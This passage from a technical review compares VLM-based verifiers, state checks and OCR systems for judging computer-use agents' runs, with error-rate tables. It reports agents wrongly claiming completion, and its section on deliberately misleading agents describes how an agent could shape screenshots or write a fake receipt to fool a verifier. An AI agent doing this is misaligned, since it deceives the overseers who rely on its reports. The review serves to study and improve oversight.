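The judge's own answer made it more careful, but also led it to reject correct details missing from that answer. BIRCH avoids much of this problem by starting from the candidates' own details. It improved all eight models tested on two benchmarks by about 3 to 10 points. It also roughly doubled the time per judgement on the one model the researchers timed.

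With BIRCH, GPT-4o was still wrong in more than half of the pairs where the extra detail was misleading. A judge can fail to correct a false claim when writing the anchor, or prefer the more detailed answer even when the anchor is accurate. The commercial models tested, GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models, are well behind current ones.

A payment checker could do the equivalent by rewriting the agent's closing message to include only what the screenshots support, then comparing the result with the original. If the checker overlooked the error notice while rewriting, the false claim would remain in both versions.

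### Misreading the picture or failing to use it

The model that judged the park answers had the right information but didn't use it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimated how common this is. They took correct responses and altered visual details, such as an object's colour or the number of objects, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They then tested whether a judge ranked the original above the altered version.

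Whenever a judge failed, the researchers checked whether it could answer the underlying question directly. They attributed the failure to misreading the image if it couldn't, and otherwise concluded that it had perceived the image correctly but followed the response instead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed in 30.5% of cases, with 14.0% attributed to misreading the image and 16.4% to following the response. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained to judge, failed in 23.5%, with 9.4% attributed to misreading and 14.1% to following the response.

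More than half of the errors therefore came from judges that could answer the question. This is only a rough measure of perception, because a judge can also answer correctly from a language prior. Both judges are small open models, so the proportions may differ in larger ones.

The judges identified the correct response more than 80% of the time when the researchers damaged both the reasoning and the visual details, but their accuracy dropped by over 10% when only the visual details were wrong. A judge that catches errors in poorly argued responses may therefore miss them in well-argued ones, so a test set for a checker should include failed runs with competent explanations.

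Park and colleagues also trained judges on about 3,000 sets of three responses: a correct one, one with altered visual details, and one with both altered visual details and damaged reasoning. The reward was highest when the judge ranked them in that order. Flex-Judge's error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%, and its errors without a misreading fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. The test used the same kind of alteration as the training, so the gain would probably be smaller on other errors.

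Agreement with people improved less clearly. In a comparison with 10,000 training examples per version, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.454 with ordinary preference data and to 0.458 with the altered responses. Rewarding the order of all three responses together raised it to 0.476. Most of the gain therefore came from preference training in general, and very little came from the altered visual details.

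### Verdicts that change with the presentation

A model that checks an agent's run has to judge a series of screenshots, and its developer has to decide how to present them. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's verdict should change when the outcome changes, but not when only the presentation does. Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, published in November 2026, tests both requirements.

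The runs take place in simple grid worlds with tasks such as opening doors in order or avoiding hazards. For each successful run, the simulator creates a matching failure by changing something in the world and repeating the same actions. A good judge passes the successful run and fails the altered one. The researchers showed the judges each run's frames either combined in one image or as separate images. The table gives the results for seven of the ten judges.

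| Judge | Successes passed, combined image | Successes passed, separate images | Both runs judged correctly, combined image | Both runs judged correctly, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 72% | 36% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50% | 67% | 28% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
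| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the presentation format. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in both formats, but only because it failed nearly every successful run, so consistent verdicts don't prove that a judge is reliable. Qwen3-235B passed two thirds of the successful runs but never judged both runs of a pair correctly.

On average, the ten judges judged 16% of pairs correctly with combined images and 34% with separate ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). There were also only 18 pairs of runs, and the prompts were worded differently for the two formats, so these results don't establish that separate images are better. The researchers also varied the frame order, visual style and amount of noise, and none of the 180 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

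A larger test with 432 pairs and a different set-up gives firmer figures for two judges. GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 32.2% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.8%. On another 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 improved from 46.9% to 76.5% when it received a written description of the simulator's state instead of pictures. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to have come from extracting the facts from the images. By contrast, the judges that Park and colleagues tested often failed even when they could answer the question.

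Edits to an image can also raise judges' scores, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) with eight older models.

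## Screenshot-based verdicts compared with human labels and machine state

To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need to know which runs really succeeded. In a grid world, the simulator provides this information. For ordinary software, researchers use either human labels or state checks, both of which can be wrong. A human label is a person's verdict after reviewing the recording. A state check is a program that reads the computer's state after the run, for example to check whether a spreadsheet cell holds the right formula.

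### What people and programs miss

People overlook small failures. Rosset and colleagues had annotators label 106 web runs, then showed them an AI verifier's verdict and reasons and let them reconsider. The annotators changed 34 verdicts, about one in six, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had marked a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 as successful because the agent had set all the right filters, although a cheaper car was visible in the results.

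Human reviewers sometimes can't determine whether a task was done as instructed. For the *AGENTHORIZON* benchmark (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators recorded themselves carrying out 850 computer tasks. Reviewers then checked whether each recording satisfied its instruction, and left out 327 because they couldn't resolve their doubts.

People who label from screenshots miss the same errors as the judge when the screenshots don't show them. If an agent fails to save a file and nothing on the screen shows this, the annotator and the judge will both pass the run, and the researchers will count that as agreement.

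State checks can read the wrong data. Wei, Ma and colleagues (*OpenComputer*, 2026) built checking programs for 33 desktop applications and tested them by running an agent on 450 simple tasks. They traced 76 disagreements to the checking program. In one case, the photo application darktable kept its tags in a different database file from the one the program read, so the program marked four of the ten requirements as failed even though the agent had tagged every photo. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76 cases. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%.

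The task itself can also be broken, for example because the reference answer is out of date. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates such cases from checker errors and agent failures. Two AI models labelled its 150 runs using the same written rules and disagreed about the verdict or the category in 74 of them. People then reviewed all 74.

### Precision and the 70% ceiling

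AgentRewardBench (2025), an early test of judges of web agents, used 1,302 runs labelled by experts. No judge exceeded 70% precision, which is the share of the runs a judge passed that had actually succeeded. The agents were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Precision depends on the runs as well as the judge. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, then

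precision = p(1 − false rejection rate) ÷ [p(1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate].

About 27% of the runs in AgentRewardBench succeeded. A judge that rejected 20% of the successful runs and passed 13% of the failed ones would have a precision of about 70% on this benchmark. The same judge would have a precision of 96% on a set where 80% of the runs succeeded.

The labels were also imperfect. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to pick an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but picked one with a mobile screenshot. The expert applied the team's own guidelines, so part of the disagreement may come from a stricter standard.

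*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a judge that did far better, though on a different set of runs. Three people rescored 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, across 16 applications. Of the accepted runs, 475 were complete successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 were complete successes. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 5.2%, but that figure is the share of rejected runs that were successes, not the share of successes that were rejected. The reported overall agreement of 97.0% implies that the judge accepted about half of all runs, which would make its false acceptance rate roughly 1% and its false rejection rate 4–5%.

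### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Browserbase published the Universal Verifier, a system for judging web agents. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the criteria, and the model tended to choose criteria that the run already met.

The opposite problem was that some criteria required things the task hadn't asked for. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, but an earlier verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed, then passed with 5 out of 6 when the criteria were revised. Better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with people during development.

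Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant ones for each. An error notice from the middle of a run can reach the judge this way even if 30 screenshots follow it. The judge would miss the notice if it received only the last few screenshots, and would have to find it among dozens of images if it received them all. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected ten screenshots for close inspection and made 65 model calls in total.

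The verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's record of its actions and then with the selected screenshots. A difference between the scores can reveal a claim with no visible support. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, while the page on its screen showed 2.8%. When the record and a screenshot conflict, the verifier relies on the screenshot. It also treats a claim that no screenshot supports as a failure, even when nothing contradicts it.

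Finally, it looks for unrequested side effects, such as an item the agent put in a shopping cart when the user had only asked for delivery times. It then judges process and outcome separately. An agent that was blocked by a login page and said so can get full marks for process but still fails on outcome.

### Results on CUAVerifierBench

The researchers tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft staff labelled the 140 runs in the first set, and contractors hired through Browserbase labelled the 106 in the second. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older systems. The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge receives selected screenshots and the list of actions, but not the final answer.

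| Verifier and model | False acceptance, first set | False rejection, first set | False acceptance, second set | False rejection, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

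The 1% false acceptance rate is probably too optimistic for new runs. The first set contained only about 59 failures, and even a verifier that passed none of them could have a false acceptance rate of up to about 5% in general. The developers had also used this set to refine the design over 32 experiments.

The second set has a different weakness, because the annotators gave its labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. Compared with the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's false acceptance rate was 5%, but its false rejection rate was 62%. Many of the changed labels seem to be corrections, like the one for the Porsche search. However, the annotators had also just read an argument for a particular verdict, and explanations can sway model judges. The experiment can't show how many of the 31 changes to "failure" were right.

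This matters for the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. The researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is one for perfect agreement and zero for chance. The verifier's κ on the second set was 0.58, and the annotators' κ with each other was 0.53–0.57. With the earlier labels, the verifier's κ falls to 0.39, against 0.57 between annotators. The claim therefore holds for κ only with labels that the verifier helped to shape.

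Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, because putting GPT-5.2 into the older systems improved them only modestly. This is a fair summary of overall agreement, since with GPT-5.2 in both, κ on the first set was 0.43 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.64 for the Universal Verifier. But false acceptance depended more on the model. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failed runs. Changing from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered the false acceptance rate by about 35 percentage points in either design, while changing the design lowered it by about 9 points with either model. The main effect of the Universal Verifier's design was that GPT-5.2, the stricter model, rejected fewer successful runs.

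### What the rates mean for 1,000 runs

Suppose a company checks 1,000 runs, of which 200 failed. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o would pass 0.45 × 200 = 90 failed runs and reject 0.24 × 800 = 192 successful ones. The Universal Verifier would pass 2 failed runs and reject 256 successful ones. The next table gives results for other rates.

| Rates used | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Share of passed runs that failed |
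|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o, first set | 90 | 192 | 12.9% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2, first set | 20 | 352 | 4.3% |
| Universal Verifier, first set | 2 | 256 | 0.4% |
| Universal Verifier, second set, later labels | 16 | 248 | 2.8% |
| Universal Verifier, second set, earlier labels | 10 | 496 | 3.2% |

At the first set's rates, the Universal Verifier makes 258 mistakes and the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o makes 282, so their accuracy is almost the same, but they suit different purposes. If a person rechecks every rejected run, they have 454 runs to review with the Universal Verifier and 302 with the older judge. The extra 152 reviews catch 88 more failures, which is worthwhile if the failures are unpaid invoices. If nobody rechecks the rejections, the company using the Universal Verifier discards or repeats 256 successful runs.

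Passing a bad run is also worse than rejecting a good one when the runs are used for training. Rejecting good runs leaves less training data, but passing bad ones teaches the agent to fail. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an agent whose developers use the Universal Verifier to select training runs. However, they select runs by the process score, which has weaker results. Its false acceptance rate, measured against human labels for process, was 4% on the first set and 20% on the second. *Fara-1.5* also reports that a judge used in simulated environments, for tasks that change stored data, makes fewer labelling errors than the Universal Verifier.

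Lenient verifiers can also inflate published scores. On WebVoyager's own tasks, the benchmark's judge marked 90.6% of runs by a GPT-5-based agent as successful, while the Universal Verifier marked 71.0% as successful. The true success rate may lie between the two, since the Universal Verifier rejects many good runs.

### Asserted and attested evidence

The Universal Verifier can only inspect what the run recorded. *VeriCUA*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong, describes a verifier that can also look for evidence on the machine after the agent has stopped. It can take a new screenshot, open a file or query a database, but it can't change anything.

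Every piece of evidence is labeled as asserted or attested. Asserted evidence is what the inspected agent says it did or intended to do, and attested evidence is an observation of the resulting state.

| Evidence | Label | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it paid | Asserted | Where to look next |
| A screenshot from before the agent pressed "Pay" | Asserted | What the agent was about to do |
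| A screenshot from after it pressed "Pay" | Attested, temporary | What the portal displayed |
| The payment in the bank's records | Attested, lasting | Whether the bank recorded the payment |

The software labels evidence by how the verifier obtained it, so the model can't relabel a claim as an observation. The verifier first explores the application, then lists the requirements and chooses checks for each. With access to the machine, it needs one lasting observation to mark a requirement as met and two separate pieces of contrary evidence to mark it as unmet. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown. The run passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. In all other cases the verifier abstains.

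The verifier can abstain when the decisive evidence is missing and leave the case to a person. The single-observation rule has a risk, though, because one query that checks the wrong thing could be enough to confirm a requirement. For example, a query might find last month's payment to the right supplier, and the verifier could take it as proof that this month's was made.

The researchers tested the verifier on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using the benchmarks' own state checks as the reference. They compared it with a VLM judge and with a program that a model writes once for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and abstentions counted as rejections.

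| Environment | False acceptance, VLM judge | False acceptance, generated program | False acceptance, *VeriCUA* | False rejection, *VeriCUA* | Runs on which *VeriCUA* abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 28.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 30% |

When the new verifier gave a verdict, it was right in 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6% of cases respectively. It also rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent wrongly reported that it had finished, and in every environment it rejected more of them than either alternative did. In one such run, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Both alternatives passed the run, but the list of stored media showed the extra files.

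Access to files and databases let the verifier reach a verdict more often, a benefit that the headline figures don't show. On AndroidWorld, the researchers also ran the verifier with visual inspection of the screen only. The extra access raised the share of runs it could decide from 45% to 82%, and it passed three of 41 failed runs in both conditions. The rules about evidence seem to have kept false acceptances low.

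On OSWorld, the verifier passed 28 runs that the official check had failed, and *VeriCUA* attributes about 18 of these to faults in the official check. Without those runs, the verifier's false acceptance rate would be 10 out of 183, or about 5.5%. The same correction might also lower the alternatives' rates.

The verifier's advantage shrinks when only a recording is available. On the hard cases that *VeriCUA* takes from Sun and colleagues' collection, the verifier scored 70.4%, while a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. The verifier is also slower and more expensive. On AndroidWorld, it took 97 seconds per run and used more than twice as many tokens as the generated program.

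### State checks against a model judge

Wei and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They scored the same 120 runs with their repaired checking programs and with a model judge, and had people label the runs. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual requirements, where the programs agreed with the human labels 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A task has about seven requirements on average, and one mistake can reverse the verdict on the whole run.

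Many of the judge's errors involved details that take up very few pixels. In one spreadsheet, the agent had typed two words into one cell when the task required two neighbouring cells, and the result looked nearly the same on screen. In other runs, the decisive line had scrolled out of view in a terminal window. The judge also first read the agent's reasoning and actions to decide which screenshots to open, so some of its errors may have come from the agent's account. The 95 out of 120 figure doesn't separate these two causes.

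Another reason the comparison favours state checks is that the team built the benchmark from tasks that a program can verify, and left out 17 tasks with requirements that its programs couldn't fully check. In a diagram, for instance, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the boxes. A judge with a screenshot might do better on those tasks. The test software also tries to save the agent's work before the check, so an agent that forgot to save may still pass.

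### Trusting the agent or lacking the evidence

A judge may pass a failed run because it accepts the agent's account over a screenshot that contradicts it, because it overlooks evidence in the screenshots, or because the screenshots do not contain the evidence. Only the first of these is text dominance in the strict sense. A company can measure it by varying the agent's closing message, as described earlier. If the verdict changes only when the company adds a bank record, the screenshots were insufficient.

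Judges that don't see the agent's closing message still pass some failures. WebJudge never receives the final answer, yet with o4-mini it passed 22% and 40% of the failures in the two sets of CUAVerifierBench. The VLM judge in the *VeriCUA* comparison received only the task and the last screenshot, and it passed 15–28% of failures. Both judges may instead have relied on what is usually true.

Lù and colleagues designed AgentHorizon to test whether judges find evidence that is in the recording. Their annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded a run for each. Swapping the recordings matches each instruction with a competent run of the wrong task. In one example, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing, colouring and exporting a pentagon. The benchmark has 523 correct pairings and 850 incorrect ones. The next table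 gives results on the 528 pairings that were hardest for three other models. A judge with tools chooses which screenshots to open, while a direct judge receives the whole run at once in shrunken images.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 19.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 24.6% | 23.3% |
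| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 34.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 38.5% | 6.2% |

Tools reduced both false acceptance and false rejection for GPT-5.5. For Qwen, they slightly reduced false acceptance but quadrupled false rejection. Part of GPT-5.5's improvement may come from larger images, since the direct version received screenshots of 512 by 332 pixels.

The researchers also tested the judge on 524 pairings with parts of the input removed. With the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, the judge passed 66% of the incorrect runs. With the instruction and only the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing. A finished logo or a sent message looks fine in the final screenshot of both correct and incorrect runs. A payment checker that receives only the final screenshot could likewise miss that the agent chose the wrong supplier several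 screens earlier.

Judges had particular trouble with unwanted side effects. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 24.1% of them, compared with more than 70% of the other two types of mistake. Judges had to name the right type to be counted as correct, so GPT-5.5 may have rejected some of the other runs with side effects for a different reason. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a run that updated a project as requested but also posted the news to a channel for all staff.

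Overlapping windows can hide evidence even when the whole run is recorded. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-Plus to judge office tasks that often involve several applications. On 100 tasks, its final verdicts agreed closely with the consensus of two people (κ = 0.83). The false passes occurred when the action history suggested success but another window covered the relevant part of the screen. The false failures occurred when the agent reached the right state briefly and then minimised or switched the window. The paper gives no separate rates for the two errors. The human annotators also worked from the recordings, so they, like the judge, could have missed that a file was never saved.

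The clearest evidence about failures that don't show on the screen comes from a very small test. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* describes a judge that reviews a run's screenshots and names the first step that went wrong. When people checked its answers on failed desktop tasks, it had found the right step in nine of the ten cases where the failure was visible and in none of the six where it wasn't. The invisible failures included an edited image that the agent never exported and a bookmark that the browser never stored. A second judge, which could read files and databases, agreed with people on 16 of 19 verdicts.

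No improvement in vision would help with an unsaved file, and *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) gives the reason in mathematical form. Let S be the final screen and Y the true outcome, with Y = 0 for failure. If

Pr(Y = 0 | S) > 0,

then a checker that sees only S, and sometimes passes runs that end there, will pass some failures. Suppose 1,000 runs end on a page that reads "Payment submitted" and the bank later rejects 20 of them. The page looks the same each time. A checker that passes every run makes 20 false acceptances, and one that rejects every run makes 980 false rejections. If it passes half of them at random, it can expect about 10 false acceptances and 490 false rejections.

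To do better, the checker needs another reading R of the machine that carries information about the outcome beyond what the screen shows. In the paper's notation, the condition is

I(Y; R | S) > 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y. A second screenshot of the same page adds nothing. The bank's record the next morning does, which is why it counted for so much in the earlier likelihood-ratio example.

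The extra readings can be limited to the steps that change stored data, which also reduces false alarms. If a check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each step, an error-free run of 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one. If only two of the steps change stored data and the checker inspects only those, the chance is about 4%. *Screenshots Are Not State* points out that this misses no lasting error, because the other steps leave stored data unchanged.

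### Agents that mislead on purpose

The runs in CUAVerifierBench came from a small agent that made mistakes, and those in AgentHorizon came from people who correctly carried out a different instruction. None of these tests used agents that were trying to make the checker accept a failed run.

An agent that makes an honest mistake usually leaves the evidence in place, but a deceptive agent could influence what the screenshots show as well as what it claims in its closing message. The Universal Verifier's rule that screenshots outrank claims would then offer less protection.

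Reading the machine's state helps only if the agent can't alter what the checker reads. In *VeriCUA*, "attested" describes how the verifier obtained a piece of evidence, not who could have changed it. A receipt saved on the computer the agent was operating would count as attested even if the agent had written it. The bank's own record is safer because the agent can't edit it.

The error rates measured on unintentional failures are a poor guide to a verifier's error rate on failures disguised as successes. To measure the difference, researchers would have to instruct or train agents to make failed runs look successful, then compare the verifier's verdicts with records the agents couldn't write to.

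## Tests on documents and camera footage

A payment checker may also have to read the supplier's invoice to confirm that the agent paid the right amount into the right account. The evidence on an invoice is text, so a model's expectations about language can affect both what it reads and what it concludes.

### How a model corrects what it should copy

Suppose a fraudster imitates a supplier called Northern Supplies but misspells the name as "Nothern". A careful clerk might notice the missing letter and call the supplier. But if a VLM transcribes the name as "Northern", a clerk who reads only the transcription won't see the error.

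Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) software works mainly from the shapes of the characters. A VLM also brings a language prior, and Bayes' rule shows how the prior can win even when the print is clear:

odds of copying the misspelling = [P(image | "Nothern") ÷ P(image | "Northern")] × [P("Nothern") ÷ P("Northern")].

Suppose the image fits the misspelling 1,000 times better, but the correct spelling is 100,000 times more common. The odds in favor of the misspelling are then 1 to 100, so the model will nearly always write "Northern". A string of random letters doesn't resemble any familiar word, so the model has nothing to correct it to.

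In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word in each of 500 documents and asked the model to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when they had scrambled its letters, in 6.0% when they had swapped in similar-looking letters, and in none when they had used random letters. Among the scrambled words, it restored those of four to six letters most often and none of eight or more.

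The researchers also altered about 5% of the characters on whole pages, leaving the print perfectly legible, and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. The table shows results for eight systems on English pages. Word errors are wrong, missing or added words as a share of the words on the page.

| System | Type | Rise in word errors, scrambled letters | Rise in word errors, similar-looking letters | Misread scrambled words restored to the original |
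|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0% |
| docTR | Conventional OCR | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0% |
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | VLM for reading documents | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General VLM | 1.9 points | 2.0 points | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 3.3 points | 3.0 points | 31% |
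| olmOCR-2-7B | VLM for reading documents | 3.4 points | 2.5 points | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 6.9 points | 6.8 points | 46% |

The paper describes the last column as shares of all altered words, but the column's categories leave out words that a system read correctly. GPT-5.4 mini misread 3.4% of the scrambled words and restored 24% of those, so it silently corrected about 0.8% of all scrambled words, compared with about 4.8% for InternVL3.5-4B. These rates are much less alarming than the column's shares, though a checker that reads thousands of invoices would still erase some clues. A general VLM can copy faithfully, as Gemini 3 Flash did.

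Altered words also made some models misread unaltered words on the same page. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.4% to 2.9% when other words had scrambled letters. A misspelt name on an invoice could therefore make the model less reliable at reading the amount.

Telling two Qwen models to copy everything exactly and correct nothing reduced the additional errors by roughly 30–50%. It also slightly raised their error rates on clean pages, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

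### Comparisons with conventional text recognition

The gap is larger when the text has no meaning. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens. They compared ordinary pages, pages with some words replaced by absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published", and pages of random letters.

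| Text on the page | Reading precision, fewest visual tokens | Middle setting | Most visual tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Some absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Absurd words hardly affected the model's performance when it had the most image tokens, so a company can reduce the problem by giving the model larger images. Larger images wouldn't be enough for random letters, on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 51 points of precision, while PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional OCR program, lost 4.9.

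Unfamiliar sequences may simply be harder for a model to read, so a fall of that size doesn't prove that the answer came from the language prior. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility about their own tests on Ancient Greek and Arabic in *Reading or Guessing?*. Altered characters increased the character error rate by 10.6–42.5 points for five open VLMs and by 2.5–6.1 points for two conventional programs. The researchers then checked how much the Greek errors depended on the image. The wrong but fluent words from olmOCR-2-7B tended to be nearly as probable without the image. Those from Qwen3-VL-8B depended on the image more than ordinary misreadings did, so errors that look alike can have different causes in different models.

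On real scans of the same kinds of books, whether the program suited the material mattered more than whether it was a VLM or conventional OCR. A conventional recogniser trained on similar Arabic books had a median character error rate of 3.1%, and the VLMs had 10.5–20.8%. Tesseract, a conventional program trained on other material, had 24.6%.

Account numbers and invoice references resemble random strings because context doesn't predict the next digit. Lee and colleagues tested how well systems could extract ten-character product codes from 150 product-compliance documents. They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of codes it found with the share of its reported codes that were right. The median F1 was 68.6% for VLMs that read the pages directly and 93.5% for two-step systems, in which one program transcribed the page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes.

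This comparison favours the two-step systems, because the direct VLMs were small open models that also had to do the work Claude did in the two-step systems. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, still scored 93.8%. The result supports testing a checker on the actual reference numbers it will handle, but it doesn't show that large VLMs read them badly.

### Invented text on damaged scans

When print is damaged, a language prior can help. Most illegible words are the ones a reader would guess. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared open VLMs and conventional OCR on 175 microfilm scans from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They measured the character error rate,

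CER = (substituted + missing + added characters) ÷ characters in the true text.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General VLM | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General VLM | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Surya-OCR | VLM for reading documents | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| docTR | Conventional OCR | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Conventional OCR | 8.2% | 10.9% |
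| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 11.9% | 20.9% |

The VLMs did much better on a typical page but failed badly on a few, for example by skipping large parts of the text or repeating a phrase until they reached their output limit. By mean score, docTR was slightly ahead of Qwen 3.6 with reasoning.

The character error rate (CER) also counts a wrong comma the same as a wrong letter in a name. If a model replaces a ten-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters, the CER rises by at most 0.5 percentage points, even though the page now names someone else. Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced names of people and countries in this way, mostly where the print was clearly legible. Some models added people to lists of names. Although the prompt included an instruction to mark unreadable text as illegible, most models produced plausible words for one patch with no recoverable writing.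 The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' language priors. The paper shows through examples that these errors occur in good transcriptions, but it doesn't report how often.

A company could use disagreement between models as a safeguard by having two different programs read each important field and sending the document to a person when the readings differ. This works only if the programs don't make the same error. Two VLMs might both read "Nothern" as the more common "Northern", so one of the programs should be conventional OCR.

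The test in *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems closer to invoice checking, but its scores are hard to interpret. The researchers blurred or covered characters on identity cards, receipts and other documents, and models had to transcribe what they could read and leave a space for anything unrecoverable. On average over 400 test items, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0% for similarity to the correct output, GPT-4o 30.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6%. But GPT-4o scored only 22.8% on the clear characters, compared with 36.1% on the unclear ones, and inventing text in damaged areas can't explain the low score on clear characters. The models may have had trouble with the required output. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model that scored 58.1%, which may partly reflect practice with the task's format.

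Newer models do better on real paperwork, but their output still needs checking. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) reports median accuracies of 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76% for GPT-5.4 on handwritten forms. GPT-5.4 invented text least often. Its accuracy was 89% on a measure that included empty fields, so scores can depend heavily on which fields are counted.

### Altered invoices and identity papers

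A checker can read every character of a forged invoice correctly and still approve it. If someone changes a total from 1,200 to 7,200, the correct transcription is 7,200. *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection* (2023) makes this point about OCR and concludes that detecting forgeries requires a separate function.

General-purpose VLMs have done poorly at that separate task. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI image editors to change one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms, typically altering 0.9% of the image. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random forged document as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.509. TruFor, a forensic program that looks for traces of editing in the pixels, scored 0.751, and DocTamper, a detector built for documents, scored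 0.563. *AIForge-Doc* calls the forgeries indistinguishable to automated detectors, but TruFor distinguished many of them.

GPT-Image-2, a newer model, also missed most forgeries in a later study. It classified nearly 85% of forged receipts and forms as genuine, even though it had generated them, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. People identified forgeries correctly 50.1% of the time.

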